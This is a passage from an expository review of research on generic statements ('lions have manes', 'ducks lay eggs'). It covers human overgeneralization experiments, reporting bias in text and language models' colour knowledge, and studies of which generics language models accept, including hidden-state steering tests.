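Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal disputed the claim that only generics behave this way. One problem is how the original study calculated its averages. Someone who accepts a generic at all five levels has an average accepted level of 50%, even though 10% was enough for them. Someone who accepts "most" whenever the figure is above half accepts it at 70% and 90%, which average 80%. That average is close to what "most" implies to a listener, so the method could hide an asymmetry there too.

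In their own studies from 2023 and 2024, they let participants choose the minimum percentage on a continuous scale. "Most", "some", "typically" and "usually" then showed an asymmetry too. Similarly, in everyday life, a person who asks for "some lemons" expects several, though a single lemon might technically count.

They also questioned whether the chain would start, because a birdwatcher who wants to inform a friend could say "about a third of lorches have purple feathers". When speakers in the 2024 study could choose between several expressions and wanted to cooperate with the listener, they tended to choose one that would give the listener roughly the right percentage. When their interests conflicted with the listener's, they chose misleading expressions. So the asymmetry can inflate beliefs, but how often it does depends on why people are talking and what else they could easily say.

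### "All ducks lay eggs"

If generics express the mind's default way of generalizing, as Leslie hypothesizes, then people must override that default to understand "all ducks lay eggs." They should sometimes fail, and judge the sentence as if it were the generic "ducks lay eggs." She compares this to a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, although a little algebra shows that it costs 5 cents.

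The three-year-olds who answered "are all fires hot?" as if it were "are fires hot?" behaved as the hypothesis predicts. Tardif and colleagues repeated that test with Mandarin-speaking children. Three- and four-year-olds treated the quantified questions like generics, and children didn't tell the two apart until they were five. The younger children could already distinguish "all" from "some" when the questions were about a small set of objects, so their answers weren't just due to not knowing the words.

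Adults in those two studies didn't make the mistake. Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011), in *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, suspected that adults would make it with a wider range of sentences. They asked 56 people to agree or disagree with 72 test sentences, mixed with plain facts and falsehoods such as "New York City is in England". Each participant saw a given property in only one form, either with "some", with "all" or as a generic.

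| Type of generic | Example | Accepted as a generic | Accepted with "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority characteristic | Tigers have stripes | 96% | 78% |
| Minority characteristic | Ducks lay eggs | 85% | 51% |
| Majority statistical | Cars have radios | 82% | 13% |
| Striking | Pit bulls maul children | 77% | 14% |

Generic overgeneralization is accepting a false universal because the matching generic is true. Both people and language models do it. In this experiment, adults did it only with characteristic properties. They accepted "all cars have radios" no more often than universals such as "all Canadians are right-handed", whose generic forms people tend to reject.

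Leslie and colleagues suggest that this is a reasonable shortcut. All normal tigers have stripes, so judging "all tigers have stripes" as if it were "tigers have stripes" leads to only a small error. Adults may have learned that the shortcut is risky for cars and radios. The shortcut leads to a large error with "all ducks lay eggs", because laying eggs is characteristic of ducks but only females do it.

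The participants were probably not just guessing about the ducks, even though 51% is close to half. In a later experiment, 40 people saw "all ducks lay eggs" next to a true alternative, either "only some ducks lay eggs" or "some ducks do not lay eggs", and said which they agreed with more. On average they had no preference for this type of property, but most individual answers were near one end of the scale or the other, and those who preferred the false sentence were confident about it.

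Memory errors support the same conclusion. In a study by Leslie and Gelman, preschoolers and adults heard sentences such as "all cats sweat through their paws". A few minutes later, both groups often remembered the sentence as the generic "cats sweat through their paws". They rarely misremembered a generic as an "all" statement.

### Ignorance, breeds and female ducks

Some people may accept "all ducks lay eggs" because they don't know the facts. Leslie and colleagues therefore asked another 40 people to judge sentences such as "male ducks lay eggs", either before or after the sentences with "all". The participants did well except on cardinals, where 73% thought females were red. The researchers dropped that item, and on the rest, participants rejected the false sentences 84% of the time.

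Participants accepted minority characteristic sentences with "all" 50% of the time when the knowledge test came last and 32% of the time when it came first. Some of the acceptances in that 32% came from people who had also failed the knowledge test. But in 19% of cases, a participant first correctly denied that, for example, male ducks lay eggs and then agreed that all ducks do. The effect was no stronger for facts that people knew less well, so ignorance can't be the main cause. Failing to think of the males at the right moment probably explains part of the effect.

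A second possibility is that people took "all ducks" to mean all breeds of duck, or only the female ducks. Every breed, such as mallards or eiders, does lay eggs. To discourage both readings, the researchers put population figures before the sentences, such as "there are 431 million ducks in the world". Acceptance of minority characteristic sentences with "all" fell to 30%. In another experiment, 16 people judged the sentences and then paraphrased them. Only 1% of the paraphrases mentioned subtypes, and 1.6% mentioned a restricted group such as females. Neither kind of paraphrase was more common among people who had made the error. But participants turned 36% of the sentences with "all" into generics.

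In *A New Look at the ‘Generic Overgeneralisation’ Effect*, Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Katsos and Stockall doubted this conclusion because people can interpret a word in a certain way without being able to report it, so the paraphrases might miss a reading about breeds. Such a reading would also explain why people tend to reject "all clocks are round", since clocks have no species. The population figures might also have made people think of a biology lesson, which could bring egg-laying females to mind.

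The experiments also tested the explanations one at a time, though several could operate together. The population figures lowered acceptance by 21 percentage points and the early knowledge test lowered it by 18, but nobody received both. If these reductions added up, acceptance would fall from 51% to about 12%, roughly the level for "all cars have radios". They may not add up, because both could work by making people answer more carefully.

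The word "all" causes problems too. Someone who says "I left all my clothes down there" probably still has a few. "All the girls built a raft" can mean that they built one together, and similarly "all ducks lay eggs" might mean that ducks as a group lay eggs. Jönsson and Hampton found in 2006 that people often considered "all ravens are black" more likely to be true than "all young jungle ravens are black". That is logically impossible, because the first sentence implies the second. Even when people saw the two sentences side by side, they made this error 46% of the time. Jönsson and Hampton suggested that people may not understand "all" the way logicians do.

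A loose "all" that means "almost all" explains the ravens and the tigers well. It doesn't explain the ducks, unless people believe that almost all ducks lay eggs. If people read "all" this way, they should also have accepted "all cars have radios" fairly often, but they didn't.

Passanisi and Hampton tested the females-only reading in another way in *Gender and Generics*. They showed Italian students made-up species that came in two forms, such as a bird with a crest and a similar bird without one. One group read that the two forms were the males and females, and the other that they were varieties unrelated to sex. If people silently add "male" or "female" to a generic, the first group should have accepted more generics that were true of only one form. With bare plurals, the first group accepted 12% of these generics and the second group accepted 58%. When the sentences used "the Rattle Bird"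 instead, the figures were 52% and 66%, which was not a significant difference. Neither result supports the females-only reading, although these sentences were generics without "all".

The strongest evidence that people narrow "all" to a relevant group comes from stories about a zoo. Participants read about three tigers at Linton Zoo and then judged "all tigers have stripes", "all the tigers have stripes" or "each tiger has stripes". In one version, a rare gene had made the tigers' fur white. Neufeld and colleagues report that, in several languages, participants who read this version tended to reject "all the tigers" and "each tiger" but accepted "all tigers" more often. This is the expected pattern if people use context to work out which tigers a sentence is about. If they treated every universal sentence as a generic, the story and the wording should have made little difference.

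A defender of Leslie's hypothesis could reply that "all the tigers" refers to three particular animals, while the hypothesis is only about claims that cover a whole kind. On that view, the experiment shows that people use context when a phrase requires it, but doesn't show how they understand "all tigers". The best explanation for the duck results may well be a mixture, with some people forgetting the males, some thinking of breeds or females, and some judging the generic statement.

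The disputes about "all" don't affect the result for Quacky, because "Quacky lays eggs" has no quantity word, but people might still read the sentence in an unintended way. Passanisi and Hampton suggest that laying eggs seems relevant to every duck, male or female, because every duck hatched from an egg. Someone who agrees that Quacky lays eggs may partly be answering a question about how ducks reproduce. A similar reading is much less likely for manes, because a particular lion either has a mane or lacks one. When Passanisi and Hampton gave students pictures and descriptions of both sexes of real animals, the students accepted 76% of generics about reproduction but only 51% of those about appearance, such as "lions have manes".

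## Yellow bananas: what text reports about kinds and what it leaves out

Someone wondering whether Quacky lays eggs can think of ducks they have seen as well as things they have read. A language model that learns only from text must base its expectations of ducks on what people have written, and people write selectively. A shopper who wants ordinary bananas writes "bananas" on the list, and adds a color only if they want green ones. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found in *The World of an Octopus* (2021) that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google Books, a huge collection of digitized books.

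The typical features of a kind are scarce in descriptions of particular things but easier to find in statements about the kind. Dictionaries, encyclopedias and picture books state outright that bananas are yellow, and so do parents teaching a child what a banana is.

### Why people leave out the obvious

Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often people mention something in text and how often it occurs in the world. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) described it as a problem for programs that collect general knowledge from text. These programs typically treat a claim as more likely to be true the more often it appears. One of them, Knext, had extracted almost a million instances of the claim that a person may have eyes but fewer than 1,600 of the claim that a person may have a spleen, although nearly everyone has both.

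How often text mentions an event also doesn't match how often it happens. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" was almost four times as common as "breathed", and "was late" was about 15 times as common as "was on time". Per mile traveled in the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes, yet plane crashes appeared in the web text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

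Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons why text doesn't reflect how common things are. The first comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People mention a man with one leg or a blue pencil, but rarely "the man with two legs" or "a yellow pencil". The second is that people write about what interests them, which is why murder gets so much attention. Interest can also counteract the first effect. People often mention that someone has brown hair, even though it is very common, because they care what other people look like.

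Ordinary features also get into text indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs. "The tree had no branches" is only worth writing because trees normally have branches. A model could therefore learn what is typical from a sentence about an exception, but a program that only counts how often two words occur together would not.

### Counting colors

Color is a convenient test because researchers can count color words in text and ask people what colors things really are. Paik and colleagues built a dataset called CoDa by asking online workers to rate how often 521 common objects come in each of eleven colors. The researchers turned the ratings into percentages (lemons came out 73% yellow) and then sorted the objects into those with a single typical color, such as carrots, those with a few, such as apples, and those that can be any color, such as cars.

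For the text, they counted phrases in which a color word came before the name of the object. The share of color *c* for object *o* is

$$P(c \mid o) = \frac{\text{count}(c, o)}{\sum_{c'} \text{count}(c', o)}$$

If a collection of books contains 432 mentions of green bananas for every 100 mentions of yellow ones, and no mentions of other colors, yellow accounts for 100 / 532, or about 19%, of the mentions.

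The counts fit the idea that people leave out the expected color. In Google Books, a color word accompanied 5.6% of mentions of single-color objects, compared with 20.3% for objects that can be any color. The color mentioned most often was correct for only 44% of the single-color objects. That is much better than the 9% expected from random guessing, so text provides some information about color, but it would be a poor guide for someone who had never seen the objects.

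Paik and colleagues then tested language models from 2019 and 2020, including GPT-2 and RoBERTa, with sentences such as "Most bananas are ___". The best model named the right color for 43% of the single-color objects, about the same as the word counts. The researchers also compared rankings of the eleven colors from the models, the people and the text, using a measure on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For single-color objects, the models' rankings scored about 0.63 against the text's rankings and about 0.40 against people's.

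They concluded that reporting bias hurts models most on single-color objects. The evidence for this is weak, because agreement with people was only slightly higher for the other two groups (0.42 and 0.43) and varied a lot from object to object. For a lemon, the measure also depends heavily on how a model ranks ten colors that lemons hardly ever have. The finding that the models agreed more with text than with people is more convincing, because the difference was large in all three groups.

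*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result with Wikipedia. Every model compared in this way matched Wikipedia's colors better than it matched people's judgments. The gap was largest for BERT, a model trained only on text, and smaller for models trained on images as well. Penguins show how text can mislead. People rated black as the most likely color for a penguin, but the top color in Wikipedia was blue, because "blue penguin" is the name of a species with its own article.

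Labeled photographs were a much better source. The most common color in the photographs matched people's top choice for 80% of single-color objects, compared with 36% for Wikipedia. But photographs can also mislead. Most of the mice in them were black computer mice, while people asked about a mouse tend to think of the animal.

The advantage of models trained on images may come partly from the text that accompanies them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a version of BERT from scratch on image captions and similar text, without the images. Its color predictions were closer than ordinary BERT's to both the photographs and people's ratings. Caption writers describe what is visible, including things a novelist would leave out. Images seemed to help too, because a model trained on both captions and images agreed with people more closely than the captions-only model did.

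### Larger models

These early results came from small models. Zhang and colleagues found that making a model bigger didn't help, but their models had well under a billion weights. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues repeated the CoDa test with the far larger GPT-3 and PaLM. Their prompt began "It is known that most bananas have the color". The table gives the results for single-color objects when the prompt also included five worked examples.

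| Source of the answer | Weights | Right color | Agreement with people | Agreement with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts in Google Books | none | 44% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3, smaller version | 6.7 billion | 54% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3, largest version | 175 billion | 82% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| PaLM, smallest version | 8 billion | 53% | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| PaLM, largest version | 540 billion | 81% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

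The smaller versions still agreed more with the text than with people, while the largest ones agreed more with people. The 81% probably understates what PaLM had learned. Liu and colleagues describe ten of its errors, and only one was a clear mistake (it classified picnic baskets as red). The others seemed to come from ambiguous questions or from the way the dataset was built. The worked examples mattered, since without them the largest PaLM got 53% and the largest GPT-3 got 71%.

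A model could learn the right color from text in which the wrong one is more common, perhaps because the word counts cover only part of the text. They include phrases like "green banana", in which people leave out the expected color, but miss generics like "bananas are yellow", in which people state it after the noun. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that large models may have learned how "most" is used, and that unusual colors rarely appear in sentences with "most". They also suggest that the large models may have memorized longer passages that resembled the prompt.

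GPT-3 and PaLM are themselves much weaker than current models, so a model today is unlikely to be wrong about the usual color of a banana. But knowing the usual color doesn't prevent mistakes about unusual bananas. A model that had simply absorbed the phrase "green banana" would expect green too often, and it would have no trouble with a photograph of a green banana. A model that calls that banana yellow has learned the typical color and is relying on it too much. Reporting bias therefore can't explain a mane on a lioness by itself. It would tend to make a model underestimate typical features, and the mistake comes from overestimating them. (Experiments with pictures of oddly colored objects, such as blue strawberries, test more directly whether the expected answer comes from text.)

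### How common generics are

Researchers have measured the frequency of generics in only a few types of text and speech, and they don't all count the same thing.

| Material | What the percentage refers to | Generics |
|---|---|---|
| Caregivers talking to children | Sentences about living things | 6.8% |
| Caregivers talking to children | Sentences about manufactured objects | 2.2% |
| Children's books | Sentences about living things | 3.3% |
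| Children's books | Sentences about manufactured objects | 2.5% |
| Parents and toddlers sharing picture books | Utterances | 4.7% |
| Psychology articles | Articles with a generic in the title, highlights or abstract | 89% |
| Experimental philosophy papers | Papers with a generic about their findings | About 70% |

*Generics revisited* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 694 children's books and the speech of 1,140 caregivers. It found 6,329 generics in the speech and 750 in the books, roughly one per thousand words in each. Generics were clearly more common for living things than for manufactured objects in speech, but in the books the difference was small enough to be due to chance. So the tendency to use more generics about animals than about artifacts, which Rhodes and colleagues report for conversation, may be weaker in writing, and therefore in the text used to train AI models.

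Parents also use generics more when they look at pictures. The 4.7% comes from a study by Gelman and Tardif that *Storybooks aren't just for fun* describes. Generics were less common when the same type of pair played with toys. In another study, parents and children used more generics about pictures of objects than about the objects themselves. Gelman and colleagues suggested that people tend to see a picture as standing for a category and an object as an individual. A parent who points to a drawing of a lion and says "lions have manes" is using the drawing as an example to teach the child about lions.

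The figures for scientific articles, which Lemeire cites in *Why Use Generic Language in Science?*, look much higher mainly because they count whole articles, and a single generic in an abstract is enough for an article to count. Language models may be making generics more common, since *Generics in science communication* reports that they often use generics when they summarize scientific texts. In *Are Generics and Negativity about Social Groups Common on Social Media?*, Peters and Ojea Quintana used machine learning to study generics about social groups on Twitter. Groups of people are only a small part of what generics describe, so we can't use such data to determine how often people online write generics like "lions have manes."

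### Finding generics automatically

Researchers need programs to find the generics among billions of sentences, which is hard because English has no special form for them. Rhodes and colleagues suggest that the generic reading may be the default unless there are signs that a sentence is about particular things. A program can rule out many sentences by looking for these signs, but the possible signs are endless.

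Bhakthavatsalam, Anastasiades and Clark (2020) built *GenericsKB* by this sort of elimination. They started with about 1.7 billion sentences, mostly from a 2001 crawl of university websites, and removed computer code, broken sentences and other noise, which left about 513 million. They then applied 27 hand-written rules. The rules allowed sentences that start with a bare plural, such as "Dogs are...", but removed those that start with "a" or "the", contain "he" or "she", or describe something in progress ("A bear is running..."). About 3.4 million sentences remained.

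That is less than 1% of the cleaned text, but it is not an estimate of how common generics are. The rules are deliberately strict, so they discard "a tiger is striped" and "the lion has a mane". They also remove negations, such as "penguins don't fly". But they keep some sentences that start with "all", "most" or "some", which aren't generics in the strict sense. Other collections of general knowledge have a similar gap. Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Penguins Don't Fly* that these collections include some generics but rarely list the exceptions.

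Grammar alone can't identify general truths. "Murder is illegal" and "Parking is illegal" have the same structure, but the first is a general truth and the second is about some particular street. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues therefore asked people to judge whether each of 10,000 sentences expressed a useful general truth, and trained a BERT model on the answers to score the rest. Two people judged each sentence, and they agreed only 70% of the time. Some of that disagreement was probably about whether a sentence was useful rather than whether it was general. In a check of 100 high-scoring sentences, about 85 met the standard. "All results are confidential" was among those that didn't.

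Yu and colleagues had more trouble, because everyday speech is messier than web pages. Their first program, also based on BERT, judged each sentence without the surrounding conversation and labeled 17,324 sentences in the caregivers' speech as generic, including "you want a bird". They then had GPT-4o, a more capable model, check all of these sentences, and it rejected almost two thirds. Human checkers found the final labels a little over 70% accurate, so the percentages in the table are approximate.

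The measured frequency of generics depends as much on the definition as on the program. Earlier studies had found that 0–3% of utterances were generic, but Mehrotra and Perfors (2019), in *Generic noun phrases in child speech*, found 10%. They counted an utterance as generic if any noun in it was generic, and they included pronouns. When Yu and colleagues included sentences with pronouns as subjects, generics about manufactured objects became more common than generics about living things, the opposite of what they found without those sentences.

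### What the wording leaves out

Even a program that found every generic would find very little in them about exceptions. "Lions have manes" doesn't specify adult males, and "Bananas are yellow" doesn't specify ripe ones. A person or a model can get these details from other sources, but the sentence about lions gives no reason to treat a lioness differently from a male.

Generic statements vary in how much they leave the reader to fill in. Lemeire compares two titles of scientific articles, "Sound waves carry gravitational mass" and "Americans overestimate social class mobility". The first is about all sound waves. The second reports that Americans' average estimate of social mobility was higher than the true level, and the researchers hadn't studied how likely an individual American was to overestimate it. A few very high estimates could pull the average above the true level even if most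 people's estimates were too low. Someone who read only the title could easily conclude that the next American they meet will probably overestimate mobility. The two titles have the same form, so a reader needs to know something about physics and survey research to tell how each one applies to individuals.

The idea that models put manes on lionesses because their training text contains so many sentences like "lions have manes" is an inference from these studies, none of which tested it. Paik and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues compared text with what models expect of kinds, not with the models' mistakes about individuals. Yu and colleagues counted generics in text and speech directed at children, not in a model's training data.

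A direct test would count the generics about many kinds and features in a model's training text, and check whether the model makes more mistakes about exceptions when the matching generic is more common. Some of the necessary text is public, including Dolma, a collection of web text that developers may have used for training. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) took many of the sentences in their ConGen dataset from Dolma for *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* The results would still be hard to interpret, because a feature that people often mention in generics is probably also common in stories and photographs. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the generics.

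## Lions have manes: why a language model accepts a generic statement

Training matched models with and without generics would take a lot of compute. Asking existing models which generics they accept is much easier, and Abassy and colleagues did this with twelve models to find out whether the factors that predict people's judgments also predict the models'. Accepting "lions have manes" and rejecting "lions are male" fits most theories of what people should say, but a model might do so for a different reason, such as the first sentence appearing more often in its training data.

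Six of the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and included versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Four were larger, among them GPT-4.1 and a 70-billion-weight Llama. These ten answered directly. The other two, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, are reasoning models from 2026, which work through a problem before they answer.

### The questions

The models answered the same three questions that Ryu and colleagues had put to people in the United States. For manes, the questions come to this:

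| Quantity | What the model rates | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | How acceptable the sentence "Lions have manes" is | −3 to +3 |
| Prevalence | How likely a lion is to have a mane, if one encounters it | 0 to 100 |
| Cue validity | How likely an animal with a mane is to be a lion | −3 to +3 |

The prevalence question is about one lion and comes without a picture, so the answer also measures the prior that the model would bring to a photograph of a lion.

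Abassy and colleagues used two sets of sentences. The first was the 84 sentences Ryu and colleagues had used, which have average human ratings. The second was 732 generics from the ConGen dataset, which people had written on the web or on Reddit. These have no human ratings, so they can only be used to test whether a model's own ratings fit the human pattern. A program proposed a comparison category for each sentence. Two people reviewed 557 of the proposals and gave the same verdict on only 394, so it is often unclear what a kind should be compared with.

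### The rule for people

Ryu and colleagues found that people judge two types of generic differently. For sentences that put one category inside another, such as "dogs are mammals", acceptability rose closely with prevalence (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). For the 64 sentences that describe a feature, such as "lions have manes", prevalence and cue validity both mattered. The best-fitting rule was

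$$A = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01(P \times C)$$

where *A* is acceptability, *P* is prevalence and *C* is cue validity, each on the scale in the table above.

Suppose someone gives manes a prevalence of 40 and a cue validity of 2.5. The rule gives −1.81 + 1.60 + 2.90 − 1.00 = 1.69, so the person should accept "lions have manes". If the same person gives being male a prevalence of 50 and a cue validity of −2, because most male animals aren't lions, the rule gives −1.81 + 2.00 − 2.32 + 1.00 = −1.13. The person should then reject "lions are male", even though they think being male is more common among lions than having a mane.

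The last term of the rule, called the interaction, makes prevalence matter less when cue validity is high. Raising prevalence by ten points adds 0.15 to the rating for manes, where *C* is 2.5, but 0.6 to the rating for being male, where *C* is −2. A generic about a rare property can therefore be acceptable if the property is distinctive.

Those two items are made up to show the arithmetic. The next table applies the rule to the real average ratings. The published coefficients are rounded, so the predictions are approximate.

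| Sentence | Prevalence | Cue validity | Rule predicts | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lions have manes | 60 | 2.23 | 1.8 | 1.53 |
| Lions are male | 68 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 0.23 |
| Ducks lay eggs | 70 | 0.54 | 1.2 | 2.76 |
| Ducks are female | 52 | −0.91 | −0.3 | −0.30 |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | 24 | 2.26 | 1.2 | 2.26 |
| Canadians are right-handed | 72 | −0.29 | 1.0 | −0.87 |

The rule puts manes above maleness for real lions too, but people were close to neutral on "lions are male" and didn't reject it. The rule also badly underestimates "ducks lay eggs" and gets the Canadian example entirely wrong. It accounts for only 55% of the variation in people's ratings of the feature sentences.

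### How models combine the two factors

The models' ratings mostly followed the same pattern, but less clearly. For category sentences, all twelve rated a generic as more acceptable when they rated its prevalence higher. The correlations were between 0.61 and 0.84 on the sentences from the human study and between 0.37 and 0.60 on ConGen. The models disagreed with each other much more about prevalence on ConGen, which includes sentences like "Rabbits are hind gut fermenters". Every model's correlation was higher on the half of the ConGen category sentences where the models agreed most.

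Abassy and colleagues tested for the interaction in feature sentences in four ways on both sets of sentences, using either the model's own ratings of prevalence and cue validity or averaged ones. The interaction had the same direction as in people in 43 of the 48 resulting estimates, and it was statistically significant in 14 of those 43. None of the other five was significant in the opposite direction.

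Noise probably explains part of the interaction's weakness. Each human rating is an average over many people, while each model gave one whole number per question. When the researchers replaced each model's ratings of the two factors on ConGen with averages over similar models, the interaction was significant in seven of the twelve models. But adding the interaction rarely helped to predict a model's ratings of new sentences, and it helped only slightly with people's ratings.

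Models and people differ more in how much the two factors explain in total. On the 64 feature sentences, prevalence and cue validity explained between 3% and 42% of the variation in a model's acceptability ratings, compared with 55% for people. The share wasn't higher for the larger models. It was 18% for GPT-4.1 and 3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, so their ratings must have depended on something else.

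### Characteristic properties

One possible explanation is that models accept a generic statement when they judge the property to be characteristic of the kind. Abassy and colleagues briefly explained to the models that a kind can be disposed to have a property even if not every member has it, then asked them to rate how characteristic each property was. In nearly every model, higher ratings went with higher acceptability, even after the researchers accounted for prevalence and cue validity. This may help explain why most of the larger models, like people, rejected "Canadians are right-handed", since nearly all the models rated right-handedness as not characteristic of Canadians.

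Characteristic properties also tend to be common, so a model could give plausible ratings by reporting only how common a property is. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested older models for this problem. They distinguish principled properties, which things have because of the kind they belong to, from statistical ones, which are merely common. Their test adds a clause saying that things have the property because of their kind. People rated "airplanes have wings" at 2.9 on a scale from −3 to +3, and still rated it at 2.6 with the added clause, "because they are airplanes". For carrying passengers, the rating dropped from 1.8 to 0.6.

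Some psychologists had argued that nobody could learn this distinction by association, since "airplanes have wings" and "airplanes carry passengers" have the same grammar. Hu and colleagues collected ratings of 208 such sentences from 84 people and compared them with eight language models. In the six smallest, including BERT and GPT-2, they measured the similarity between the model's internal representations of, for example, "airplanes" and "have wings". The similarity was greater for principled properties, but the difference largely disappeared once they controlled for prevalence. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings instead. GPT-3.5's ratings barely differed between the two types of property after the same control, but GPT-4's differed clearly.

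GPT-4's success suggests that a model can learn the distinction by predicting text. It doesn't show that size explains the result, because Hu and colleagues measured the small models differently from the large ones. A small model might have done better if it could have answered the question.

The newer results support that suspicion. Abassy and colleagues compared sentences like "ducks lay eggs" with sentences like "cars have radios", whose properties people consider slightly more common but less closely tied to the kind. With prevalence controlled, seven of the twelve models rated properties like laying eggs as more characteristic. The seven included three small models but not the 70-billion-weight Llama. There were only twelve sentences of each type, so a model may have failed by chance.

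### Striking properties

Leslie's account also gives a special role to striking properties, such as carrying malaria. The measure of strikingness was each model's rating of how alarming, dangerous or noteworthy it would be to learn that a particular member of the kind had the property. Every model gave its highest ratings to the sentences that psychologists classify as striking.

The strikingness ratings had almost no effect on acceptability. In most models, strikingness had no effect beyond that of the other factors, and where it did, it usually made a generic less acceptable. If strikingness compensates for low prevalence, it should matter most for rare properties, but no model showed that pattern. The models accept many generics about dangers, but the danger is apparently not the reason they do.

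People may not be very different in this respect. In Hermans and colleagues' study of alien groups, danger had only a small effect, and only when about half the group had the feature.

Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues, who created ConGen, found evidence pointing the other way when they used the models' probabilities instead of their ratings. They took sentences about social groups and checked whether "all", "most", "some" or no quantity word made the rest of the sentence most predictable. "All" usually fitted negative stereotypes best, and "most" fitted positive ones. They attribute this to how striking the negative properties are. Another possible explanation is that people who write insults about a group often use "all", and the models learned the pattern from them.

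### Whether the statement is true

To look for factors that psychologists might have missed, Abassy and colleagues had the six small models explain their reasoning before rating each sentence. They collected 1,510 explanations and compared the words in those that ended in acceptance with the words in those that ended in rejection. The first group contained words like "correct" and "fact", while the second contained "incorrect" and "misleading" and often included the objection that the sentence "implies all".

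The researchers used these to ask all twelve models two more questions, one about how accurate the statement is (factuality) and one about how far it claims more than is warranted (overreach).

Factuality had the largest weight of all six factors in almost every model. The four earlier factors explained 28% of the variation in the small Qwen2.5 model's ratings of ConGen's feature sentences, and adding factuality and overreach raised this to 64%. Overreach had a smaller effect and mostly lowered acceptability.

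It is not very surprising that a model accepts most of the generics it rates as accurate, because asking whether "ducks lay eggs" is accurate is close to asking whether it is acceptable. The factuality rating therefore partly restates the acceptance it was meant to explain. The two ratings do differ, since the models rejected up to a quarter of the statements they rated as accurate. But this doesn't explain why a model rates "ducks lay eggs" as accurate when half of all ducks don't. Prevalence and characteristicness both predicted the factuality ratings, so these psychological factors seem to influence acceptance mostly by affecting whether the model rates the statement as true. People may judge generics in the same way, but nobody has asked them to rate factuality.

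The six factors together also explain little of the variation in the two reasoning models' ratings of the natural feature sentences, only 10% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and 20% for Qwen3.8-Flash. One possible reason is that most generics people write are true, so a capable model may rate nearly all of them highly, leaving little variation to explain.

Some individual sentences show how the models' judgments depart from people's:

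- **"Lions are male" and "Ducks are female".** People are nearly neutral about both. Almost every model rejects them and rates them as inaccurate, which is closer to what Leslie's theory says than people's own answers are.
- **"Engineers are male".** People reject this, with an average of −1.29, though they think most engineers are male. The models also agree that most engineers are male, and reject the sentence as inaccurate and overreaching.
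- **"Knives cut people".** People accept this at 2.39. Five of the six small models reject it, although all six call it accurate. Abassy and colleagues suspect that safety training has made small models reluctant to endorse statements about harm, but the same models accept "car crashes kill people".
- **"Tables are 10 feet long".** People tend to reject this. Almost every model accepts it, including some that rate it as inaccurate, perhaps because they took "acceptable" to mean "grammatical".

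The last example shows a possible problem with the whole method. If a model sometimes rates grammar when asked about acceptability, some of the unexplained variation comes from the question rather than from generics.

### Shifting the hidden states

A correlation between two ratings doesn't show that one causes the other. Abassy and colleagues therefore intervened inside the six small models. As a model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The test had three steps:

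1. The researchers recorded the hidden states while the model read the questions about each factor, for ConGen's feature sentences.
2. For each factor, they estimated the direction in which the hidden state moves as the model's rating of that factor rises and its ratings of the other five stay the same.
3. While the model read the acceptability question, they added this direction to its hidden state at one layer and measured how much the acceptability rating changed.

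In symbols, they replaced the hidden state *h* with

$$h' = h + \alpha r d$$

where *d* is the direction, *r* is the typical distance of hidden states from their average, and *α* is the size of the push, either ±0.5 or ±1. As a control, they pushed the hidden state just as far in a random direction.

They also tried a gentler version that swapped positions between sentences. If a sentence was rated low on some factor, such as prevalence, they moved its hidden state along that factor's direction to the position of a sentence rated high, and vice versa. These swaps move the hidden state only as far as real sentences differ from each other. The table gives the range of effects across the six models, in points on the acceptability scale.

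| Direction | Effect of a push | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.59 to 2.50 | 0.05 to 1.79 |
| Prevalence | 0.47 to 1.82 | 0.11 to 0.72 |
| Cue validity | 0.30 to 1.81 | 0.04 to 0.58 |
| Characteristicness | 0.18 to 1.52 | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| Strikingness | 0.22 to 0.51 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Overreach | −0.88 to −0.11 | −0.58 to 0.00 |
| Random | −0.09 to 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.02 |

Pushing toward overreach lowered the acceptability rating in every model, which means the directions encode more than "answer with a high number". Most of the questions used the same scale from −3 to +3, so directions that encoded only a high answer would have raised the rating.

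The swaps were necessary because a large push along a direction can change the answer even if the model makes little use of that direction with ordinary sentences. A large push along the strikingness direction clearly raised acceptability, but a swap had almost no effect.

The comparison between factors is less secure than the table suggests. All the figures come from the layer where factuality had its strongest effect, and the other factors might have had stronger effects at other layers. The method also assumes that each factor corresponds to a single straight direction, and it changes the hidden state at only one token. Nobody has run the test on the larger models, where characteristic properties made the most difference to the ratings.

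### Surprisal

A model asked for a rating may misread the question, as perhaps happened with the tables. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how well the model predicts the sentence instead. The surprisal of a word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the word, so an expected word has low surprisal. The same quantity serves as the error during training.

Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues used surprisal to ask which quantity word fits a generic best. They built ConGen for this purpose, with 2,873 sentences in their original context, of which 970 are bare generics. For each sentence they made versions with "all", "most", "some" and no quantity word, and calculated the average surprisal of the words that state the property:

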